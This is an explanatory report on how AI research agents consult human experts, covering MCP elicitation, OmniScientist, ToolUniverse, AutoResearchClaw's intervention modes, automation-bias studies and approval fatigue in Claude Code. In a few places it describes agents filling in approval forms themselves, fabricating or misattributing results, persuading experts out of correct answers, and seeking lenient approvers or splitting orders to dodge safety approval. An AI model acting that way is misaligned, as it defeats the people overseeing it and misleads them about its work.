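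Elicitation changed in July 2026. Before then, the server sent its question while the original tool call stayed active (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). Now the server ends the call by returning a result marked "input required" with its questions. The client collects the answers and repeats the original call with them attached (Model Context Protocol, 2026 announcement). The server can also include a token that records its progress, which the client returns unchanged (Model Context Protocol, *Multi-round-trip requests*).

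This design does not require a connection to stay open, so a person can take an hour to reply without hitting the limits that end a blocking call. However, the client must keep the original call and the token until the person answers. The server should sign any token it relies on for an approval, because the token passes through a program the server does not control. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard, uses the same forms and reply types but sends the request directly over a connection that stays open.

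For AI scientists, a bigger limitation of elicitation than its simple forms is that the question goes to whoever is using the client, usually the researcher who started the run. That person may well be the right one to choose between compounds A and B, but isn't the kidney biologist. To reach the biologist, the laboratory still needs a queue like ToolUniverse's or some other way to forward the question.

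The server also relies on the client for evidence that a person answered. In form mode, the reply passes through the client, so an agent that controls the client could fill in the form itself. URL mode protects better against this. The client shows the user a web address and asks for consent to open it, and the user then responds on the server's own web page. The specification requires URL mode for passwords, access keys and payment details, which must never pass through the client. This mode would also suit approvals of expensive or dangerous actions, because the server can check who has logged in to its page. However, "accept" in URL mode means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server must confirm separately that they approved the request.

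### OmniScientist: people as participants

*OmniScientist* (2025) proposes a research protocol in which people and agents are equal participants and either can message the other. It criticises existing protocols for treating scientists as outside users, whose discussions in chat apps and meetings are missing from the research record.

An agent can send two kinds of request. REQUEST_REVIEW names a piece of work, such as a draft survey or some code, and the criteria for judging it. The agent's task then enters the WAITING_FOR_HUMAN state. REQUEST_DECISION asks a person to choose between options, such as two feasible routes for a synthesis. A person can reply with APPROVE, which includes a code computed from the exact version of the work, or with REJECT, which includes a reason the agent can use to make a new plan.

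These messages fit approval and escalation better than ToolUniverse's single tool does. The version code has the same purpose as Duke University's tokens for trapped-ion experiments. If the agent changes the work after approval, the code no longer matches. The choice between compounds A and B would go to the project leader as a REQUEST_DECISION. But none of the four messages fits a plain factual question, such as whether tubule cells make a protein, so the agent would have to present its evidence as work for review. No message covers an expired request either, so a laboratory would need its own rule to get a task out of WAITING_FOR_HUMAN.

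All messages go through a central hub, which registers the participants, tracks who belongs to which project, and uses that to route each message. The hub can therefore send a question to the biologist on a particular project, which ToolUniverse's specialty label doesn't allow. The hub also stores every message permanently. Each hypothesis, piece of code or other result has a ledger recording who created, refined or approved it, and when.

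*OmniScientist* calls an approval in this record "legally significant". That depends on the law and the institution's rules, and the hub cannot check whether the approver understood what they were approving. The record makes it much easier to find out later who approved what, but it will have gaps if people keep making decisions in conversations outside the hub.

### Records, consent and retention

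After a failed experiment, a laboratory may need to find out whether the biologist gave bad advice, the agent misread good advice, or the question left out something important. To do so, it needs the full question and context, the versions of the data the expert saw, the reply, the expert's identity, timestamps, and a record of what the agent did next. Toloka, which sells a competing service, points out that regulated industries require records of who reviewed what, and claims that open-source servers typically do not provide them. That claim is at least consistent with a reply tool that has no field for the expert's name.

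The question may contain information the agent has no right to share. ToolUniverse lists medical consultation among its uses, and the context field accepts any text. If the kidney datasets came from patients, the agent could paste in details that identify one of them, and every expert who opens the list of pending requests would see those details. The patients' consent to research may not cover this. Software could screen the context for names and record numbers before the question enters the queue, but it is safer to send a link to the data, so that the existing access rules control who can open it.

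Experts also need to know how their replies will be used. A biologist who gives a quick opinion may not expect it to be quoted in a paper or used to train the next version of the agent. The laboratory should settle these uses, and whether the expert gets credit, before the first question.

A permanent record can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. A laboratory could avoid this by storing patients' details outside the permanent log and keeping only a reference to them in the log. It could then delete the details when required and still have a record that the consultation took place. ToolUniverse's documentation instructs operators to define their own procedures for retention, consent, authorisation and staffing before they deploy the server.

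### What ToolUniverse has tested

In their status report of 16 August 2026, the developers acknowledged that much work remained. On a fresh installation, a client on the same computer found all five tools. Two clients then completed a synthetic request and response, and the web server for the expert interface passed its health check. The developers also imported the system privately into their online platform and tested it there as its owners.

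These tests show that a message can make the round trip, but not that the system is ready for a busy laboratory. The developers say they have not finished work on concurrency (several requests at once), resource measurements, retention and consent procedures, or deployment on a production web server. They also have not tested whether the platform keeps independent callers apart, so one group's agent may be able to read another group's questions. They advise keeping the deployment private.

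The ToolUniverse paper shows the expert tool in a research workflow. Gao and colleagues connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to the full collection of more than 600 tools and had it look for a better cholesterol drug. The agent identified eleven possible protein targets and gathered evidence on each, including existing drugs, binding sites and literature. It then called consult_human_expert so that a scientist could guide the final choice, which was HMG-CoA reductase, the enzyme that statins block. The agent next picked lovastatin as a starting point, screened similar molecules and found two candidates: pravastatin, an approved drug, and a molecule that others had already patented for cardiovascular use.

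The paper does not report the question, the expert's reply or how long the reply took, and it includes no run without the expert for comparison, so it does not measure how the consultation affected the result. A large effect was unlikely in this case because statins are among the best-known drugs in medicine, and an agent with access to the literature would probably have chosen their target without help. The developers' own shorter account, Gao, Zhu and Zitnik (2025), in *From Models to Scientists*, describes the choice of target without mentioning an expert.

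The researchers also guided the work outside the expert tool. They had to prompt the agent at each stage, and they chose the molecule for the patent search themselves, based on the agent's output. Even a comparison with and without consult_human_expert would have measured only part of the human contribution.

Gao and colleagues suggest another use for the tool, close to the compound example, in which an expert could check whether the relevant tissue makes a target before the agent takes compounds further. In the cholesterol study, the expert had to help choose the target before the agent looked up where the body makes HMG-CoA reductase. The agent later found high levels in the liver, as intended, but also in the gut and brain, which it took as a possible explanation for side effects.

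## What the expert sees and how the answer is used

A consultation server delivers good and bad questions equally quickly. The expert usually sees only the agent's request, not the run behind it, and has to guess or look up whatever the agent leaves out. The agent then has to work out how to act on the expert's answer, even when its own evidence contradicts it.

### What a request should contain

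Suppose the agent in the compound example sends the kidney biologist this message: "Compound A is our strongest candidate and its target is well supported in kidney. OK to proceed?" A busy biologist would probably say yes, even though the message gives them almost nothing to check. It leaves out compound B and the second dataset, and it doesn't distinguish the whole kidney from its tubule cells. The agent also asks for permission, which the biologist has no authority to give, when it needs a fact.

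A better request would have seven parts, each of which gives the biologist something to check.

| Part | Invented entry | What the biologist can check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | We can afford to make one compound. Do kidney tubule cells make compound A's target? | Whether this is the right question |
| Options | A if they do, B if they don't, or hold the order and stain some tissue | Whether an option is missing |
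| Evidence | Gene active in whole-kidney samples (link to data); almost no protein in tubule cells (link to images and antibody number) | Whether each source supports the claim |
| What the agent tried | Confirmed that both datasets refer to the same protein; has not analysed a third dataset, which would cost $300 | Whether a cheap check would settle it |
| Uncertainty | 90% sure that they do; the main doubt is the antibody | Whether the doubt is in the right place |
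| Default | Without a reply, the order stays unsent | What silence would cost |
| Deadline | Thursday at 5 p.m., when the assay slot lapses | Whether there is time to look properly |

This takes a minute or two to read. A biologist who has used the antibody may recognise the problem from its number alone.

Each figure the expert sees should link to the run that produced it, because an agent can report a real number for the wrong experiment, metric or run. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes these misattributed numbers from fabricated ones, which no run produced. An expert can't spot a misattributed number by judging whether it looks plausible. The link should lead to the raw output because language models tend to read a signal into errors and to be too optimistic about mediocre results, according to *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous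 research.

Some faults show up only in the logs and code. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites an evaluation of two AI scientists that found cherry-picked benchmarks and overlap between training and test data, faults that readers of the final paper could easily miss. Biologists won't read a full log to answer one question, but software can help them search it. Scientists using *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) can question "audit agents" that have access to a run's saved record, and have used them to clarify experimental details, find the relevant code and reproduce results.

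A clear layout saves time but doesn't necessarily improve the expert's judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its standard display lists every step, with summaries in between. With this display, people comparing the cost of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets ended up with a wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, the log recorded three items in a shopping cart that held two, and the participant believed the log.

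The researchers then tried other ways to summarize a finished run. A flowchart of the agent's process worked worst, and people often excused a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. A list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions worked best. But when the team built this list into a new interface, participants found errors faster without being noticeably more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The samples are too small to estimate the size of these effects, but the results are a good reason not to treat a well-presented request as a safeguard in itself.

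### Forms of answer

The agent also has to decide what kind of answer to ask for.

| Form | Cost to the expert | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | One click, plus however long they spend checking | Take the step or stop; a bare rejection gives it nothing to replan with |
| Choose an option | Comparing the options | Act at once, but only on an option it thought of |
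| Edit the plan | Reading the plan closely enough to change it safely | Follow the new text directly, after checking that later steps still fit |
| Give free advice | Writing a few sentences | Learn something it had not considered, but it has to interpret the words |

Free-form advice suits the tissue question, and approve and reject buttons suit the purchase. The project leader can choose from a list of compounds, as long as it includes a "neither" option.

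Agents seem to use the narrower forms more often. When Emami and colleagues instructed an agent to ask the user before every action, it asked for an assessment of its work in 71% of its 92 questions and for a correction in only 4%. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model, and received only automatic replies, so a better model with a real expert might ask differently.

Rejecting an agent's proposal should take as little effort as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. If approving takes one click but rejecting requires a written paragraph, experts will therefore approve some proposals they don't agree with.

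### ResearStudio: pausing, editing and resuming

*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes an open-source research agent that keeps its plan in a text file, TODO.md, which the user can edit during the run. A planner model breaks the task into a checklist, and an executor model carries out the first unfinished item with tools such as web search and a terminal. The planner then reviews the result and updates the checklist, and the cycle repeats. A web page shows every action and file as the run proceeds.

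The user can press pause at any time, which holds back all further calls to the language models. They can then rewrite the checklist, correct a data file or script, or run commands themselves. Saving a change updates the shared workspace and notifies the executor, which works from the new version once the user presses resume. The system saves each version of a file, so the user can also undo a change. In the compound example, the biologist could insert "stain diseased kidney tissue" above "order compound A", so the agent would have little to interpret.

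Yang and Weng illustrate the benefit with an agent that miscalculated the volume of some Freon-12, a refrigerant, at the bottom of the Mariana Trench. Its search returned two temperatures, 1–4°C for the surrounding water and 400°C for hydrothermal vents. It chose 400°C, looked up the wrong density and gave an answer that was wrong by orders of magnitude. Yang and Weng argue that a user watching the log would have paused the run and written "use ambient temperature of 4°C" into the plan. The two tissue datasets pose the same kind of problem, because two sources that disagree can each be right about a different place.

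Yang and Weng ran all their tests without people, so nobody watched the system or edited its plans. It answered 74% of the questions correctly on the test set of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, so an editable plan is at least compatible with good autonomous work. The tests did not measure whether editing improves the results. Yang and Weng acknowledge that users need enough expertise to spot subtle errors and that constant monitoring is tiring. If the agent itself stopped to ask which temperature to use, the user would not have to watch it or press pause.

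A laboratory would also need a separate way to stop its equipment, because a synthesis robot that already has its instructions would keep running after the models are paused.

### Turning the answer into action

Free-form advice takes the most work to interpret. Suppose the biologist replies, "That antibody is useless in kidney. I'd want to see diseased tissue before spending money, though." The agent has to separate a fact about the antibody from a recommendation to wait. Wang and colleagues used their trained questioning model for this. Even with the smaller version of the model, which has 7 billion parameters, the agent completed 78% of hard Minecraft tasks and took 122 seconds of the expert's time on each. Both results were better than when the expert was shown the raw log.

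The agent should then confirm its interpretation by stating what it will do, such as "I will ignore the second dataset and hold the order until we have stained diseased tissue." This lets the biologist see the consequences and object. If the agent only repeats the biologist's words, as in "You consider the antibody unreliable," a misunderstanding could go unnoticed. The agent can skip this confirmation for steps it can easily undo.

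An approval should cover only the step the expert saw. If the budget holder approves an order for compound A, the agent still needs permission to run the assay or to order a second batch next month. Similarly, a biologist who edits the third line of a plan and presses resume may never have read the seventh, so the agent shouldn't treat the edit as approval of the steps below it.

Some answers are worth keeping for later runs. The antibody problem will matter again whenever the laboratory studies kidney tissue. But an agent that saves it as "staining data are unreliable" will later discard good evidence about the liver. The agent should store the biologist's exact words and the conditions under which the answer applies. It should also check an old answer with the expert before relying on it for an expensive step. It should store approvals only as a record of what someone once allowed.

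### How well experts review AI proposals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Anchoring is the related tendency to give too much weight to the first answer you see. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, warns that a reviewer who anchors on the agent's framing may measure agreement with the agent instead of testing its claim. Most of the controlled evidence on these biases comes from medicine.

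In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a mid-2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. This group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower than the other half's after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the drop there was about 28 points. About 70% of the participants used the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

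Experience only partly protects experts from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, so the study shows how strong the effect can be but not how often it occurs in a clinic.

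*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) measured a milder effect. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. AI support improved accuracy overall, but inaccurate advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Giving good, independent advice half the weight is reasonable, so this reliance is a problem only when the advice is bad. Experts may also estimate the same image differently two weeks apart, with or without an AI.

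*A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, found that four of its studies reported no automation bias, while nine did. The effect was weak or absent when domain experts did tasks from their own work, and strongest among paid online workers with no stake in the answer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics where physicians' notes were statistically indistinguishable with and without the chatbot's help. This suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show how they would have handled a serious error.

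A reviewer's confidence is not a reliable sign of a good review. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reports a study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made an error the automatic checks did not catch. Participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 errors. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

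A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 that came after an intervening correct task. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

A warning about the specific case can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating based on the average judgement of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. An AI scientist's request could include a similar rating from models that had no part in the work. The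 rating would be wrong if all the models made the same mistake, and a green light might then make the expert less careful.

### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combination scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

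Combining people with an AI beat either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

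In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options showed losses (−0.27). Tasks that involved creating content, such as text or images, did significantly better, though their average gain of 0.19 could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

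The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's models. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Explanations without such feedback were associated with losses (−0.31), while explanations with feedback were associated with gains (0.30), though the uncertainty range for the gains includes zero. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so something else may explain the difference. A laboratory can easily tell the biologist how compound A turned out, but in research that result may take months to arrive.

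How the clinician and the AI exchange opinions also seems to matter. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored far higher than either. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases with a more structured exchange. The clinician and the AI each gave a diagnosis, and the AI then produced a table of where they agreed and differed, with the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The 70 clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its diagnosis first and 82% when they did, compared with 75% without the AI. Even with its help, they didn't outscore the AI alone, which averaged 87%.

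In the trial, clinicians scored 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. This offers little support for hiding the agent's recommendation until the expert has answered, which a designer might do to prevent anchoring. However, this AI was usually right, so leaning towards it helped. When the agent is less reliable than the expert, as in the tissue question, the biologist should answer before seeing the agent's 90%.

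The agent can also anchor on the expert's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first and in 3% when the AI went first. An agent should therefore record its own answer before it reads the expert's. Independent answers are valuable because people and models make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined people and models were more accurate than either alone.

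### What an expert adds when the agent is more accurate

An agent that beats experts on average can still lack a fact that decides a particular case. Emami and colleagues describe a complexity theorist who wrote up a theorem with Gemini 3 Pro. The model planned and drafted the paper and expanded the proofs. The theorist pointed out relevant earlier work that it had missed and corrected a false assumption in a lemma. Newer models may well catch such an error themselves, but they still can't look up unpublished results.

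If the agent is better than the biologist at weighing datasets, it should ask whether the biologist knows anything about the antibody or the tissue samples, and weigh the reply with the rest of its evidence. It shouldn't ask which compound to make and then adopt the answer. Asking for information gives the agent the expert's knowledge without their errors of judgement, which probably cause the losses found by Vaccaro and colleagues.

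Greater accuracy also gives an agent no claim to set the project's aims or to take over responsibility for its safety.

### When the agent believes the expert is wrong

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that tubule cells make the target, but the biologist replies that they do not. If the biologist is right 97% of the time and judges independently, the agent's odds of 9 to 1 in favour fall to 0.28 to 1, or a probability of 22%, and it should now lean towards compound B. If the biologist is right only 80% of the time, the probability falls to 69% and compound A remains the better choice.

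In both cases the agent is less certain than before it asked. If a mistake costs $40,000, as assumed earlier, choosing B on the reliable biologist's advice has an expected cost of about $8,700, compared with $4,000 for choosing A before the consultation. A $1,000 tissue stain that would settle the question is clearly worth buying. Disagreement is often a reason to run another test before deciding who is right.

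One reason for the agent to defer is that it is often overconfident. The biologist may also have good reasons that they didn't write down. And an agent that argues well can talk an expert out of a correct answer, much as the planted errors misled trained physicians. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to human judges. An expert who gives in may therefore be responding more to how well the agent argues than to the evidence.

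But an agent that always defers wastes the information it has. The expert saw only a short request and may have missed a dataset or misread a unit. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who had already answered took a second look after seeing the analysis of an AI that was more accurate than they were. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

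An agent that disagrees with an expert's objection should contest it once, with evidence the expert can check. For example, it could ask a biologist, "Two other groups used a different antibody and did find the protein; does your objection apply to them?" The biologist can examine that evidence, but could only take "I am 90% confident" on trust. The agent should also state what result would change its mind.

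How the agent should use the expert's answer depends on who has the right to decide. In a consultation, the agent may go against the advice, but it should record the disagreement and show it to whoever approves the order. If the project leader has chosen compound B because of a factual mistake, the agent should point out the mistake and then accept the leader's decision. If the leader prefers a safer project, the agent has no grounds to object.

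If the safety officer refuses approval, the agent must accept the refusal even when the agent is right. The agent may send the officer new evidence, but it must not repeat the request until someone gives in, look for a more lenient approver, or split the order into parts that need no approval.

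## How often to consult: approval gates, interruptions and expert time

Every request takes an expert's time, and an expert who gets too many will answer late or stop reading them properly. Researchers can find out how much expert input is worth the time by running the same research projects with different amounts of it and comparing the results, as Liu and colleagues did with AutoResearchClaw.

### AutoResearchClaw's seven intervention modes

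AutoResearchClaw takes a project through 23 stages. Stages 1 to 8 define the problem, search and screen the literature, and produce hypotheses. Stages 9 to 15 design, run and analyse experiments, and end with a decision to proceed, adjust the experiment or return to form new hypotheses. Stages 16 to 23 draft, review and revise the paper, then check its quality and citations. An intervention mode sets which stages take human input.

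| Mode | Where it takes input | Valid papers | Mean quality (1–10) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 25% (2) |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening (stage 5), experiment design (9), final quality check (20) | 10 | 5.03 | 50% (5) |
| CoPilot | The same three, plus hypotheses (8), result analysis (14) and paper draft (17) | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% (7) |
| Thorough | Eight phase boundaries | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% (3) |
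| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 50% (5) |
| Pre-Experiment | Stages 5, 8 and 9 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% (3) |
| Post-Experiment | Stages 14, 17 and 20 | 6 | 5.08 | 50% (3) |

Each of the seven modes ran once on each of ten topics, for 70 runs in all. The topics were small machine-learning comparisons, such as how best to tune a random forest. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5. The percentages leave out the 13 runs that produced no valid paper, so CoPilot's 87.5% means that seven of its eight valid papers were accepted, out of ten topics attempted.

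Liu and colleagues conclude that input at a few important points works better than either full autonomy or approval at every stage. In their account, early input makes the experiments feasible. On one topic, it cut the design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, which fitted the computing budget. Late input keeps the paper's claims in line with the results, but it can't make up for missing data. Of the 13 failed runs, 11 stopped at the drafting stage, where the system will not write a paper without usable measurements.

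### How far to trust the comparison

A script supplied the expert advice in these runs, a limitation that *Agon* (2026), a paper on another research system, also points out. A script doesn't get tired, misread a request or take a day to reply, so the comparison can't show how frequent interruptions affect people.

It is also unclear why Step-by-Step did worse than CoPilot. Every mode received the same advice at the stages it covered, and Step-by-Step covered all six of CoPilot's. It should therefore have had the same advice plus 17 further inputs, mostly plain approvals, yet its papers scored about two points lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that approvals at unimportant stages add noise. They may be right, since any extra text can change what a language model does next. But CoPilot could also pause at other stages through SmartPause, and with only one run per topic, some of the gap may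 be due to chance.

The quality of this system's papers depends a lot on luck. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues ran the autonomous mode three times on each topic and kept the best paper. The average score rose to 5.62, higher than that of every assisted mode except CoPilot, although only three of the ten papers reached the acceptance score. A run costs $3 to $15 in model fees, so two extra runs may well cost less than an hour of an expert's time.

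The paper does not name the grader for the seven modes. On the topic where the autonomous run got eight identical results, Full-Auto scored 4 and CoPilot scored 8. Both scores came from the pipeline's own quality check at stage 20, one of the stages where CoPilot receives advice. The script for this topic also included an instruction to check that the methods gave different results, which they had not done in the autonomous run. A real expert might not have thought to ask for this check.

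CoPilot's lead was much smaller in a test on 25 topics, where two AI reviewers graded the code, its execution and the analysis instead of the finished paper. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1, compared with 0.596 for Full-Auto, and most of the difference came from the analysis. Together, the results make it plausible that well-placed advice helps, but they are too weak to show that six is the right number of interventions or that asking more often does harm.

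### Other comparisons of autonomous and assisted research

*Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier system with an autonomous mode and a co-pilot mode. In co-pilot mode, a researcher checks the work after each subtask, such as the literature review, and either lets the agents continue or has them repeat it with notes. Ten PhD students reviewed 15 papers the system wrote in autonomous mode and gave them 3.8 out of 10 on average. Accepted papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, average about 5.9. An automated reviewer gave the same 15 papers 6.1, which is a good reason to be careful with any comparison graded by a model.

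Researchers who used co-pilot mode rated the experiments in their own papers at 2.4 out of 5, while the students had given 3.2 to those in autonomous papers from the same model, o1-mini. The two groups of raters may have had different standards, so the lower score doesn't mean that human help made the papers worse. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which builds on the system, cites the original study as showing that co-pilot mode can improve quality.

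In *PaperClaw*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a paper produced autonomously with one that a person had helped refine. The judge, Claude, gave both the same marks for soundness and experimental rigour but found the assisted paper clearer. The results table lists overall scores of 6.5 and 7.0, while the text reports a tie at 7.0. The comparison is weak either way because the papers were on different topics. Another autonomous run stalled before producing any results, and its draft scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues reasonably conclude that human steering mainly helps the weakest runs, but they did not show a person rescuing the stalled run.

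A judge that reads only the paper may also miss serious faults. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that papers by the best agent tested matched the average human conference submission when reviewers saw only the manuscript. Agents' scores dropped sharply when reviewers could also check the files behind the papers. The faults included fabricated results and experiments too small to support their conclusions.

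*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, has the cleanest design of these comparisons. An agent built benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks for AI systems, with different amounts of human advice. A good benchmark is valid but hard, so lower model scores are better here. In one benchmark, models had to judge whether a reply to a peer reviewer resolved the reviewer's criticism. Meta's Muse Spark model scored 84.4 on the agent's best version when a person described the aim in one sentence, and 43.5 when a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material. Muse Spark scored 90 on a benchmark that an agent built alone, on a topic it picked itself, so the one-sentence instruction had achieved little.

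For another benchmark, on finding hidden bugs in training code, the agent made little progress for five rounds, and Muse Spark still scored above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run into two copies. One continued alone, while the other received three instructions from a person: make the tasks last several hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and test how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark scored 88.1 on the best version from the unaided copy and 64.2 on the best from the guided copy. The gap was wider for a model that had played no part in the process, which scored 83.8 and 48.8.

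Both copies had the same history, so differences in topic or early luck can't explain the gap. But this was a single run, and a harder benchmark isn't always a better one, though AI judges also checked each version for validity. The result suggests that a laboratory should focus more on how specific the advice is than on the number of consultations. A stall is also a natural time to ask for advice, like the run of failures that triggers a request in AHCE.

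### What a queue does to the cost of asking

Suppose a biologist can answer six requests an hour, or one every ten minutes on average. If requests arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour and the biologist can answer μ an hour, the standard formula for a queue with one server gives the average wait before the biologist starts on a request:

wait = λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours

With three requests an hour, the wait is 3/(6 × 3) of an hour, or 10 minutes. With five, it is 5/(6 × 1) of an hour, or 50 minutes. Two thirds more requests make the wait five times as long because the biologist has little spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

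| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait | Average time until reply | Replies within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2 min | 12 min | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 10 min | 20 min | 22% |
| 5 | 83% | 50 min | 60 min | 8% |
| 5.5 | 92% | 110 min | 120 min | 4% |

ToolUniverse's default limit of five minutes is too short for a shared expert, as the last column shows. Even with no queue, 61% of this biologist's answers would take longer than that. For 90% of replies to arrive in time, the limit would have to be about 46 minutes if the biologist gets three requests an hour, and about 2 hours 18 minutes if they get five.

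A longer wait also changes when an agent should ask. Suppose the biologist's time costs $20 per question, each hour of delay costs the laboratory $240 in idle equipment, and a mistake costs $1,000. At three requests an hour, the reply takes 20 minutes, so asking costs $20 plus $80 for the delay. By the basic rule, the agent should ask when it is less than 90% sure. At five requests an hour, the reply takes an hour, so asking costs $260 and the threshold drops to 74%. The agent should now act alone when it is between 74% and 90% sure, although it would have asked the biologist on a quieter day.

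Even these thresholds are too high, because each request also delays the ones behind it. At five requests an hour, one more request adds six hours of waiting, one for the agent that sent it and five for the others. Its full cost is $1,460, more than the cost of the mistake it might prevent. At three an hour, the full cost is $180 and the right threshold is 82%. An agent that counts only its own wait will ask too often, so the server should show agents the full cost of a request, as the queueing rule of Saketos and colleagues does.

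The formula assumes that many agents send requests independently and that answer times vary widely. With only a few agents, waits are shorter because an agent waiting for a reply sends no more requests. Waits are longer if requests come in bursts, for example when the laboratory starts all its runs at the same time and they reach experiment design together.

Adding a second biologist cuts the average wait at five requests an hour from 50 minutes to about two, if the two share the queue and either can answer any question. The expert time each run needs also depends on the intervention mode. At ten minutes per request, a Step-by-Step run takes nearly four hours of an expert's time, compared with one hour for CoPilot's six fixed stages and half an hour for Gate-Only.

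### Approving without reading

The queue formula also assumes that the expert takes the same care over every request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which this was far from true. A research vendor hired by the company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which an agent asked permission to run commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

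The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and they were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the testers refused only one in seven dangerous commands, so people could do much better on their own code and still miss most of them.

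In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Plans are rarer and easier to disagree with, and a person who reads one can change hours of work. This is another reason for agents to request approval for whole experiment plans instead of individual commands.

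Too many permission requests can also lead people to switch them off. Of active command-line users, 49.5% had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

Experience may change how people supervise as well as how much. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. But Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, rather than approving each action.

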